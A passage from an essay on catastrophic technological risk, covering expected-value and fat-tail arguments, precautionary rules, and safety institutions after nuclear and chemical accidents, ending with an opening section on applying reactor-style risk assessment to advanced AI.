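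A 2008 report by Mangano and Steven Giddings gave better grounds for confidence. It made three arguments, and the collider is dangerous only if all of them fail. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left similar ones inside the Earth. If they were both stable and uncharged, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

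Ord and colleagues admired these arguments but wanted more analysis. They calculated that even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They would not assume such a low figure without a reason. They were right to ask for one, though physicists knew of no plausible mechanism that would destroy the Earth, which was already a fairly good reason.

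### Why extinction might be a special loss

Those 1,000 expected deaths include only people alive today. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years.

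Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives. Reducing its probability by one in a million would be worth 100 million lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 if we count only people alive today. Mogensen similarly argues in *Doomsday rings twice* that even small changes in the risk deserve enormous weight, given how many people could exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point.

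Many people reject these sums because they think preventing someone's birth harms no one, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. They can still regret the end of science, music and whatever else people hoped to pass on. Hans Jonas thought we had a duty to keep humanity going that did not depend on adding up future lives. But these reasons do not justify multiplying the harm by 12,500, as counting 100 trillion future lives does.

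### Weitzman's theorem

An economist can reach a similar conclusion without counting the unborn. Suppose a technology has a one in 10 chance of killing 10 people, a one in 100 chance of killing 100, a one in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the total grows as long as the list continues. If each tenfold increase in deaths instead made the accident 100 times rarer, the total would never exceed about 1.1 expected deaths. A probability distribution has a fat tail when outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme.

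Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that global warming may have a fat tail. He combined 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled and took them to imply a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. These figures left out the gases that thawing soils would release. A simple formula shows how much the omission matters:

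warming in °C = 1.2 / (1 − *g*)

Here *g* measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. A value of 0.83 gives about 7°C of warming. The thawing soils add about 0.067 to *g*, which raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded the higher temperatures down, giving a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C within about two centuries, and called the probabilities "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

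Earlier estimates of the chance of extreme warming now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2°C to 5°C of warming. That leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 5°C, not counting extra warming from greenhouse gases released by thawing soils.

Weitzman based his theorem on assumptions rather than these numbers. He assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. He also assumed that nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so scientists have to estimate the spread from a finite number of studies.

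If analysts knew the exact spread of possible outcomes, and outcomes followed a bell curve, extreme losses would be so rare that the expected loss would be finite. But if they have to estimate the spread, they must allow for the possibility that it is much wider than it looks, which gives the distribution a fat tail. As losses get worse, the value of extra consumption then rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of extra consumption is infinite. More studies make the tail thinner, but no finite number of studies makes it thin enough for that expected value to be finite.

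Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything now to guarantee themselves a little consumption in the future. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by putting a limit on how bad the end of civilisation could be, much as economists put a finite value on preventing one death. The result of any cost-benefit analysis then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

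*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In its simplified model, *α* measures how much people dislike risk, and *k* measures how quickly the probability of very low consumption shrinks as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is finite whenever *k* + 2 is greater than *α*. For example, it is finite when *k* is 1.5 and *α* is 2.5, but infinite when *k* is 1 and *α* is 3.5.

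He also rejected the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting us were one in 10 followed by a million zeros, and nobody would do that. The theorem also doesn't include policies, and if no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes give us no reason to choose one policy over another.

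Nordhaus then looked at past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is weaker evidence, because the societies all survived those collapses, so the data cannot show how bad an unprecedented one would be.

Weitzman (2011) answered that he cared more about the basic ideas than about their particular form. Suppose two equally credible advisers disagree about whether you need fire insurance. You would buy it, because you could lose much more by wrongly going without insurance than by wrongly buying it. This is a good argument for strong climate policy, and it works with finite losses and ordinary probabilities.

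### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Even finite losses cause problems for expected value reasoning if there is no limit to how large they can be. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal thinks the mugger is extremely unlikely to keep this promise. But Pascal believes in maximising expected value, so the mugger can get the wallet by promising a large enough reward.

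Philosophers call a view fanatical if a large enough reward always makes up for a tiny probability of getting it. Hayden Wilkinson defends such views in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Most people would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a slightly lower chance of saving far more lives. After enough such trades, the chance of success is tiny. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must therefore reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

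One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that each extra life adds less value than the last, so that the total can never pass some limit. Wilkinson objects that the value of saving lives would then depend on how many good lives there had already been. Deciding whether to take a gamble today might require finding out how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas examine the drawbacks of each way to resolve the paradox in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of life. She can exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, and then keep trading, each time for ten times as many years at 99.9 per cent of her current chance. After 10,000 exchanges, the prize is an unimaginably long life, but she has only about a one in 22,000 chance of getting it.

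If she always trades, she is reckless and will almost certainly die at once. If she stops, she is timid, because at some point she will not give up a thousandth of her chance for any number of extra years. Her remaining option is to approve of every exchange but prefer the first ticket to the last. Her preferences are then inconsistent, and she may have no best choice among the tickets. Beckstead and Thomas call the problem a paradox because all three responses are hard to accept.

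Real decisions rarely require us to solve the problem of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. A 5 per cent chance of disastrous warming is not tiny, and neither is one core melt in a few thousand reactor-years. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about advanced AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are also far from tiny.

Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answered that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works only if the two chances are exactly equal. When the stakes are astronomical, the slightest reason to think one more likely would settle the decision. Ignoring a danger that nobody can explain is more sensible, even without a precise rule for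 when an explanation is good enough.

### Rules for choosing without probabilities

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm justifies action before anyone has proved the harm or knows its probability. Cass Sunstein's main objection, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that a strong version forbids everything. If we must not do anything that might cause a disaster, we cannot run nuclear reactors, because they might melt down. But we cannot close them either, if that means burning more coal and warming the climate.

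The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the rule applies. Borrowing from John Rawls, he proposed choosing the option with the best worst case only when:

- we have no reliable probabilities;
- we care little about what we could gain beyond the minimum that this option guarantees;
- the other options could have results we cannot accept.

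He added that the outcomes we consider must be realistic. John Harsanyi's example of a traveller who would refuse a job in Chicago for fear of a plane crash does not meet his conditions, because she has good accident statistics and cares about the job. The case of a collider that might destroy the Earth does not meet them if the danger is far-fetched.

Gardiner's rule is much more reasonable than a general ban on risk, but it applies to fewer cases than its supporters might like. Climate change meets the first and third conditions fairly well. It less clearly meets the second, because a poor country may gain a great deal from cheap coal. It is also unclear how to apply the rule when every option has a realistic and unacceptable worst case.

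In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein proposes his own precautionary principle for catastrophes. Governments would give special attention to the worst outcomes, even when these are unlikely or their probability is unknown, and buy a margin of safety against them. But they would also consider what the precaution costs, whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and whether the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. This is the most useful of these rules for a government, mainly because stricter versions don't weigh precautions against their costs and risks. The size of the margin remains a matter of judgement.

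The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that disbelief is often a bigger problem than uncertainty. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people who know a disaster is possible still do not believe it will happen until it does. TEPCO's treatment of the tsunami warnings at Fukushima fits this description. Dupuy's remedy is to treat the disaster as a certain part of the future and then act to prevent it.

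Dupuy's advice to treat a future disaster as certain seems contradictory, because a disaster that we prevent was never certain. His answer is to allow a small chance that the disaster will not happen. The advice works better as a way of thinking than as a literal belief. In fault tree analysis, the analyst similarly assumes that the plant has failed and works backwards to the causes. But a government that treated every possible disaster as certain could not decide which to prevent first. To set priorities, it needs probabilities, even rough ones.

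### Germany's ethics commission

Long before Fukushima, Germans were arguing about whether to reject nuclear risk outright or weigh it against the benefits. *The Lessons of Chernobyl and Fukushima* (Vogt 2012) describes this division among the churches. The Catholic theologian Wilhelm Korff proposed weighing costs and benefits in 1979, while the Protestant church rejected nuclear power categorically after Chernobyl.

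After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its 17 members included scientists, politicians, business people and church leaders. Their report, *Germany's Energy Transition* (2011), recorded differing positions on nuclear power. Those who rejected it categorically argued that nobody could put a limit on the harm from a reactor accident, so it made no sense to multiply that harm by a probability and compare the result with other risks. Fukushima strengthened their view because the accident happened in a technically advanced country and exceeded what the plant's designers had prepared for.

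The members who preferred to weigh the risks replied that no energy source is completely safe, and that a country should compare all the consequences of each one, including how likely they are. Both groups nevertheless concluded that Germany should stop using its reactors as quickly as "lower-risk" energy could replace them, and the commission thought this was possible "within a decade".

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, partly because the government, according to Vogt, created the commission to work towards a quick phase-out. The two arguments also depend on different facts. If the harm from a reactor accident has no limit, Germany should close its reactors almost regardless of what replaces them, but if the risks can be compared with those of other energy sources, it should close them only when the replacement is safer.

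That difference soon mattered, because closing the first reactors led Germany to burn more coal. Vogt opposed nuclear power but had warned against replacing it with more fossil fuel. Anyone on the commission who took the comparison seriously had a reason to keep some reactors running until Germany had closed more of its coal plants.

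## The rules and organisations created after accidents

After a major accident, most governments have kept the technology and changed who inspects it, who must disclose its dangers and who pays for the damage. Germany, which responded to Fukushima by giving up nuclear power, is an exception. It is hard to tell how well these reforms work because disasters were already rare before them.

### Inspection by other companies

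Within weeks of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utility executives had decided they needed a way to help each other focus on safety, as one of them later told the NRC. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, have traditionally visited each plant about every two years to watch the staff at work. They record each weakness and its causes, then check that the company fixes it. INPO also grades every plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and keeps the grades confidential. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO has about 300 staff, compares data from all its members' plants, and sends them reports on accidents and near misses.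 Nobody did this in 1977, when a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse.

INPO was often not lenient with the utilities, even though they pay for it and their chief executives sit on its board. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that the public does not distinguish between nuclear companies, so an accident at the worst plant could close even the best one. INPO also revealed the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, where a bad grade was humiliating.

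Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent its earlier warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the two most senior executives lost their jobs. INPO prevailed only after the NRC had closed the plant, although *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites the case as a sign of INPO's power.

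Insurance adds to the pressure. Trout notes that the utilities' own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, accepts only companies that belong to INPO.

The American nuclear industry's performance has improved since Three Mile Island. A year after the accident, reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time, but by 2010 they had been above 90 per cent for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). However, the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and many reactors later passed to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) links the second change to a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance.

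No American power reactor has had a core melt since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At the worldwide rate that Raju observed, the chance of going that long without one would be about 9 per cent. American reactors are therefore probably safer than the historical average, but we cannot tell from the record how much INPO contributed.

A reactor can also run without interruption while a dangerous fault develops. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid, which had been leaking for years, had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had recognised the damage.

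INPO's confidentiality makes it easier for managers to admit mistakes, but it also prevents a plant's neighbours from learning when INPO gives it a bad grade. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

INPO now has trouble recruiting new companies. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in an Energy Department programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework designed for large plants. Rees's explanation suggests another reason. A start-up with no operating reactors has less to lose from someone else's accident than a company with 20, although its own accident could hurt every company in the industry.

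At the same time, the NRC is reducing its own inspections. In March 2026 it approved changes that, combined with other changes, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), some inspections took many hours and found very little, and plants have performed better since 2000. Two resident inspectors will stay at each plant.

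The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the reduction by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and says INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's. But companies take INPO seriously partly because they fear the NRC. David Victor, a political scientist on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that companies in general regulate themselves when they expect the government to step in if they don't. Inspectors may also have found so little either because the plants had few problems or because managers fixed them knowing inspectors were coming. The NRC could have learned which by cutting the hours at only some plants first.

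### Making the operator prove its case

Before the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, British inspectors mainly checked whether oil companies had followed detailed rules. An inspector had visited the platform weeks before the explosion and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called such inspections superficial. In his 1990 report, he recommended that each operator produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its platform is safe enough.

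From 1992, offshore operators in Britain had to identify what could cause a major accident, show that they had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and provide a refuge where the crew could survive a fire. They could not operate until the Health and Safety Executive accepted their safety case. This made the people who knew the platform best responsible for assessing its risks, and they could no longer defend a dangerous design by saying that it broke no rule. British nuclear and chemical companies already had to do something similar before 1992.

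No comparable disaster has happened on a British platform since. But if such accidents happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of having none from 1988 to 2026 would still be about 15 per cent.

The loss of a Royal Air Force plane showed how the method can fail. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft that had been in service for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with Ministry of Defence staff. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a review in the London Review of Books.

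The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and had not told the ministry how much work remained. Everyone involved assumed that the plane was safe because it had flown for so long. The safety case had become a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

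More money would not necessarily have helped. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants charged over £3 million for a second Nimrod safety case. It also quotes Cullen's warning, from a later inquiry into a rail crash, that safety cases were "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the method encourages this mistake, because people who must show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to UK MAA (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator set up as a result of his review. A new name alone would have achieved little. A regulator can do more by paying independent engineers to look for accidents that the operator's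 argument has missed, although QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, did not stop a bad safety case from going through.

### Telling the neighbours

After a toxic cloud escaped from a chemical plant at Seveso in July 1976, the plant's owner took more than a week to tell the Italian authorities that the cloud contained dioxin. The authorities began evacuating residents about two weeks after the accident. In 1982 the European Community adopted a directive, named after the town, to prevent such delays. Companies that stored more than a set amount of a dangerous substance had to tell the authorities about it, plan for accidents, and make sure that people nearby knew what to do.

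A second directive, in 1996, required governments to consider the distance between dangerous sites and homes when planning new development. A third, in 2012, gave the public more access to information, including online.

It is hard to measure how many accidents the Seveso directives prevented, because systematic European reporting of major chemical accidents began only with the first directive. The planning rules came too late for many towns. In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing 31 people. The factory was subject to the directive, but the city had grown up around it over several decades, and its safety studies had not covered an explosion of that kind. France then passed a law that let the state buy out people living near existing sites.

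The United States passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, after Bhopal and a 1985 leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that sent more than 100 people to hospital. The act requires companies to tell local officials and fire departments which dangerous chemicals they store. Many must also publish how much of each listed chemical they release every year.

Publishing annual figures on their releases seems to have embarrassed companies into polluting less. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that when the government first published the figures, the companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value in a day. Reported releases fell by about 45 per cent from 1988 to 1998. Some of the fall may be due to other environmental laws and to changes in how companies estimate their own releases.

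But sudden disasters are a different problem from routine pollution, because a list of chemicals is useful in an emergency only if someone has turned it into a plan and trained people to follow it. In 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had told state officials about the ammonium nitrate, but the firefighters were not prepared for it to explode.

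Disclosure can also help attackers. In 1999 Congress restricted public access to companies' descriptions of their worst possible chemical accidents because it feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. Residents can still read the descriptions in government reading rooms, but few are likely to go there.

### Investigators who cannot punish

Congress created the US Chemical Safety Board in 1990, after Bhopal and a 1989 explosion that killed 23 workers at a Texas plastics plant. The Board began work in 1998. It investigates serious chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it does not issue citations, according to ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). Its investigators are therefore not building a case against the person who made a mistake, which makes it easier for them to ask why the mistake seemed reasonable at the time.

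After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Board found that most of them had been in or near temporary offices parked beside dangerous equipment. It urged the American oil industry's trade association to change its guidance on where companies could put such offices, and the association did so in 2007. Companies could move their own temporary offices without understanding everything that had gone wrong at Texas City.

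The Board's main weakness is that others can ignore its recommendations. In 2006 it reported that exploding or burning dust had killed 119 American workers since 1980, and asked the federal workplace safety agency to write a standard. Fifteen months later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The agency started work on a standard in 2009 but abandoned it in 2017.

President Trump's budget for 2027 would end the Board's funding. This is his sixth attempt since taking office in 2017, according to OPB (2026). Congress rejected the earlier five and gave the Board $14 million for 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reports that even the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, has lobbied to keep the Board. At the NRC's implied value of $10 million for each death prevented, preventing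 one or two deaths a year would justify the Board's cost.

### Separating the regulator from the promoter

The United States separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion before it had a major reactor accident. Congress had given the AEC both tasks in 1954, and some of the AEC's leaders feared strict rules more than weak ones. Walker and Wellock quote a commissioner, Willard Libby, who worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the new industry before it got started. The AEC lost much of the public's trust during the dispute over emergency cooling in the early 1970s. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave reactor safety regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

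The new regulator was still reluctant to impose large costs on companies. In late 2001 its staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so that engineers could look for cracks, but they let it run until February. Workers discovered the hole in the lid during that shutdown. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost to the company had influenced the delay.

Japan separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion only after Fukushima. Its old regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority, created in September 2012, has five commissioners and reports publicly on its meetings with companies. It made utilities upgrade old plants to meet new standards, and only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2025. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault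 beneath it, the first such refusal under the new standards. But the government can still bypass the Authority. In 2023 it moved the legal limit on a reactor's working life into a law that the economy ministry controls, although one commissioner objected.

Since 2025 the United States has instead been reducing the NRC's independence. According to Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026), the White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules, and the president settles any disagreement. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had spoken publicly about the importance of independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to ProPublica (2026). It also found records of a meeting at which Seth Cohen, now an Energy Department lawyer, told attendees to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do".

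Between January 2025 and February 2026, 443 people left the NRC and 57 joined. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency was losing its most experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC has finalised a rule that lets companies applying for commercial reactor licences reuse evidence from a reactor that the Energy or Defense Department has already authorised. The NRC says it will still judge the safety of each commercial plant itself.

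Other changes reduce outside scrutiny. A rule from November 2026 sets strict deadlines for hearings in which people contest a licence, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Under another rule, the NRC's independent committee of reactor experts would no longer automatically review licence renewals or regularly examine the NRC's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). This second rule is expected to save only about $390,000 a year. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

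Supporters of these changes argue that slow licensing has kept safe reactors from being built, and an elected government may reasonably want more of them. Reusing good test data is also sensible. But White House review has not always made the NRC faster. The NRC had a rule for fusion power plants ready to publish in May 2025, and the White House was still reviewing it the following February. Officials who expect credit for new reactors are also poorly placed to judge whether they are safe. The clearest test of the NRC's remaining independence will come when its staff find a serious fault in a design that the Energy Department has already approved.

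### Duties between countries

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments agreed on two conventions. One requires a country to promptly notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect their safety, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and provide help.

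The duty to notify is hard to enforce when a government denies that anything happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, the site of Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers accident prevention. Every three years, each member reports on its civilian reactors and the others question it. The convention has no penalties. Members must effectively separate their regulators from bodies that promote nuclear energy, yet Japan belonged for years while its economy ministry both regulated and promoted it. The United States also belongs, so other members can now ask about the Energy Department's influence on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to upgrade existing plants.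 The United States and others resisted, and in 2015 members settled for a non-binding declaration.

Nuclear companies formed their own international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. It copied INPO's system of peer review and now covers almost every commercial reactor in the world. WANO let Soviet and Western engineers visit each other's plants, which their governments had rarely allowed. But TEPCO was a member, and WANO's reviews before 2011 focused more on how people operated a plant than on whether its design could survive a tsunami. WANO has since widened its reviews to cover design and emergency preparation.

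WANO also lacks some of what made INPO effective. No international regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO's advice, and WANO's members answer to many governments and insurers. Gallier reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several companies left WANO's Moscow centre for the one in Paris. The reviews continued, but companies can hardly be frank with inspectors from a country that is attacking theirs.

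### Who pays for an accident

The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957, a month before a fire at the Windscale reactor in England released radiation over the surrounding countryside. It did not follow a disaster. Companies had refused to build reactors without protection from ruinous claims, and Congress wanted reactors. The government originally provided most of the cover, but since 1975 Congress has shifted the cost to the industry. The present arrangement for large reactors is:

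| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | An insurer, from a policy that the plant's owner must buy | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all the large reactors, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Beyond that | Nobody is liable, and Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

The owners pay the second layer in annual instalments. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the first layer. An accident that cost as much as Fukushima, around $200 billion, would use up both layers and leave more than 90 per cent of the damage uncovered.

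Critics call the cap a subsidy because companies do not pay to insure the damage above it. The subsidy's value depends on how often accidents exceed the cap, so the dispute over it is largely the old dispute over accident rates. If the uncovered $184 billion in damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years, the subsidy is worth $18.4 million per reactor each year. At once in a million reactor-years, it is worth $184,000. Published estimates also vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

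Trout argues that capping liability need not make companies less careful. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so even unlimited liability stops at bankruptcy. Victims may do better with a cap well above the company's wealth and insurance that guarantees the money. Trout also defends the other two features of nuclear liability. It is strict, so victims need not prove negligence, and exclusive, so one party is responsible for every claim, which saves years of litigation.

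Trout's argument about the cap is convincing on compensation but less so on whether owners will be careful. The owner of the damaged plant contributes the same amount per reactor to the second layer as every other owner, however reckless it was. A company worth $10 billion might lose everything under unlimited liability, but under the cap, with one reactor, it would owe only $166 million beyond its insurance. It would still lose the plant, which is a strong reason to be careful, but that loss is no larger if the radiation reaches a city. American law is also less strict than Trout's description suggests. Companies give up their usual defences only after the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and it decided that Three Mile Island was not one.

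The shared second layer gives each owner a reason to watch the others. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls it a "suicide pact" and argues that it led utilities to create INPO. It probably wasn't the main reason, because in 1979 each reactor's share was $5 million, a small sum compared with the cost of losing a plant or the public's permission to run one. The incentive is stronger now, because a company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at someone else's plant.

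### Whether reform needs a disaster

Safety rules and organisations sometimes change before anybody dies, though people who work on safety often say they don't. Examples include Price-Anderson, the abolition of the AEC and the legal status of the NRC's expert committee. Congress put the committee into law in 1957 and required it to publish its reports, after the AEC had concealed the committee's doubts about the reactor near Detroit. But Price-Anderson also gave the industry something it wanted, and a law is easier to pass before a disaster when the companies it covers are asking for it.

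Biology provides a better example of restraint. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, and in 1976 the US government issued safety guidelines for the research it funded, although nobody had been hurt. The government loosened the guidelines as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. Restraint was easier for these scientists because they were a fairly small group who mostly knew each other, and a short pause did little to set back their work.

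American and Japanese regulators responded differently to the risk that a reactor would lose all alternating current. In 1988, the NRC required American plants to prepare for such a blackout, on the basis of risk studies and smaller power failures rather than a disaster. Japanese officials considered the same danger in the early 1990s, decided that long blackouts were too unlikely to require new measures, and did not act until after the Fukushima disaster. The American rule would not necessarily have prevented that disaster, because it typically required plants to cope for four to eight hours, and Fukushima was without power for days.

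The ignored warnings at Davis-Besse, Bhopal and Fukushima support the pessimists less than they seem to. We remember them because disasters followed, whereas a sea wall raised in time gets little attention, so the famous cases exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. They also leave out false alarms, which make it harder to know which warnings are worth spending money on.

A disaster is not enough to produce reform either, as the 14 deaths at the Georgia sugar refinery showed. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, argues that a crisis briefly opens a "window" in which people can pass proposals they have already worked out. Several of these reforms fit that account. Cullen could recommend safety cases because chemical plants on land already used something like them, and INPO's founders borrowed heavily from the nuclear navy's inspections.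 It is therefore useful for someone who expects a disaster to draft the rule beforehand and test it on a few willing companies, even if nobody in power is ready to listen.

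## What accidents can tell us about the risk from advanced AI

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment, safety cases and numerical risk limits for machines such as reactors and oil platforms. Some researchers now want to apply these methods to artificial intelligence (AI). They are most concerned about general-purpose models, which learn their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A developer can give such a model software tools and leave it to work through a long task alone. People call a model working this way an agent, and each attempt at a task a run.

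*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has very many, and that AI is harder to detect and changes faster. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

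### What would have to be alike

An accident at one reactor is evidence about others because reactors have similar parts, keep the same design for decades and can release only the radioactive material they contain. Advanced AI differs on each of these points, and on two more:

| What makes accident evidence useful | Reactors | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates for parts | Long records for pumps and valves | No separate parts with known failure rates |
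| A stable design | Plants run for decades | Developers may replace a model within months |
| Independent safeguards | Often, apart from common-cause failures | Copies of a model share its faults |
| A limit on the damage | Set by the fuel in the plant | Unknown |
| No goals | Steam does not search for a way out | Agents search for ways to complete a task |

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a power grid to illustrate the first difference. A grid's generators, lines and transformers each have their own failure rate. Nobody can yet divide a modern AI model into parts in this way, so analysts lack the component failure rates they need for a fault tree.

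AI has no stable design, so old evidence about it loses its value quickly. In the model that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque weighted towards recent years, a ten-year-old reactor accident still counted about an eighth as much as a new one. In a similar model for AI, the weight might have to fall to an eighth within a year or two.

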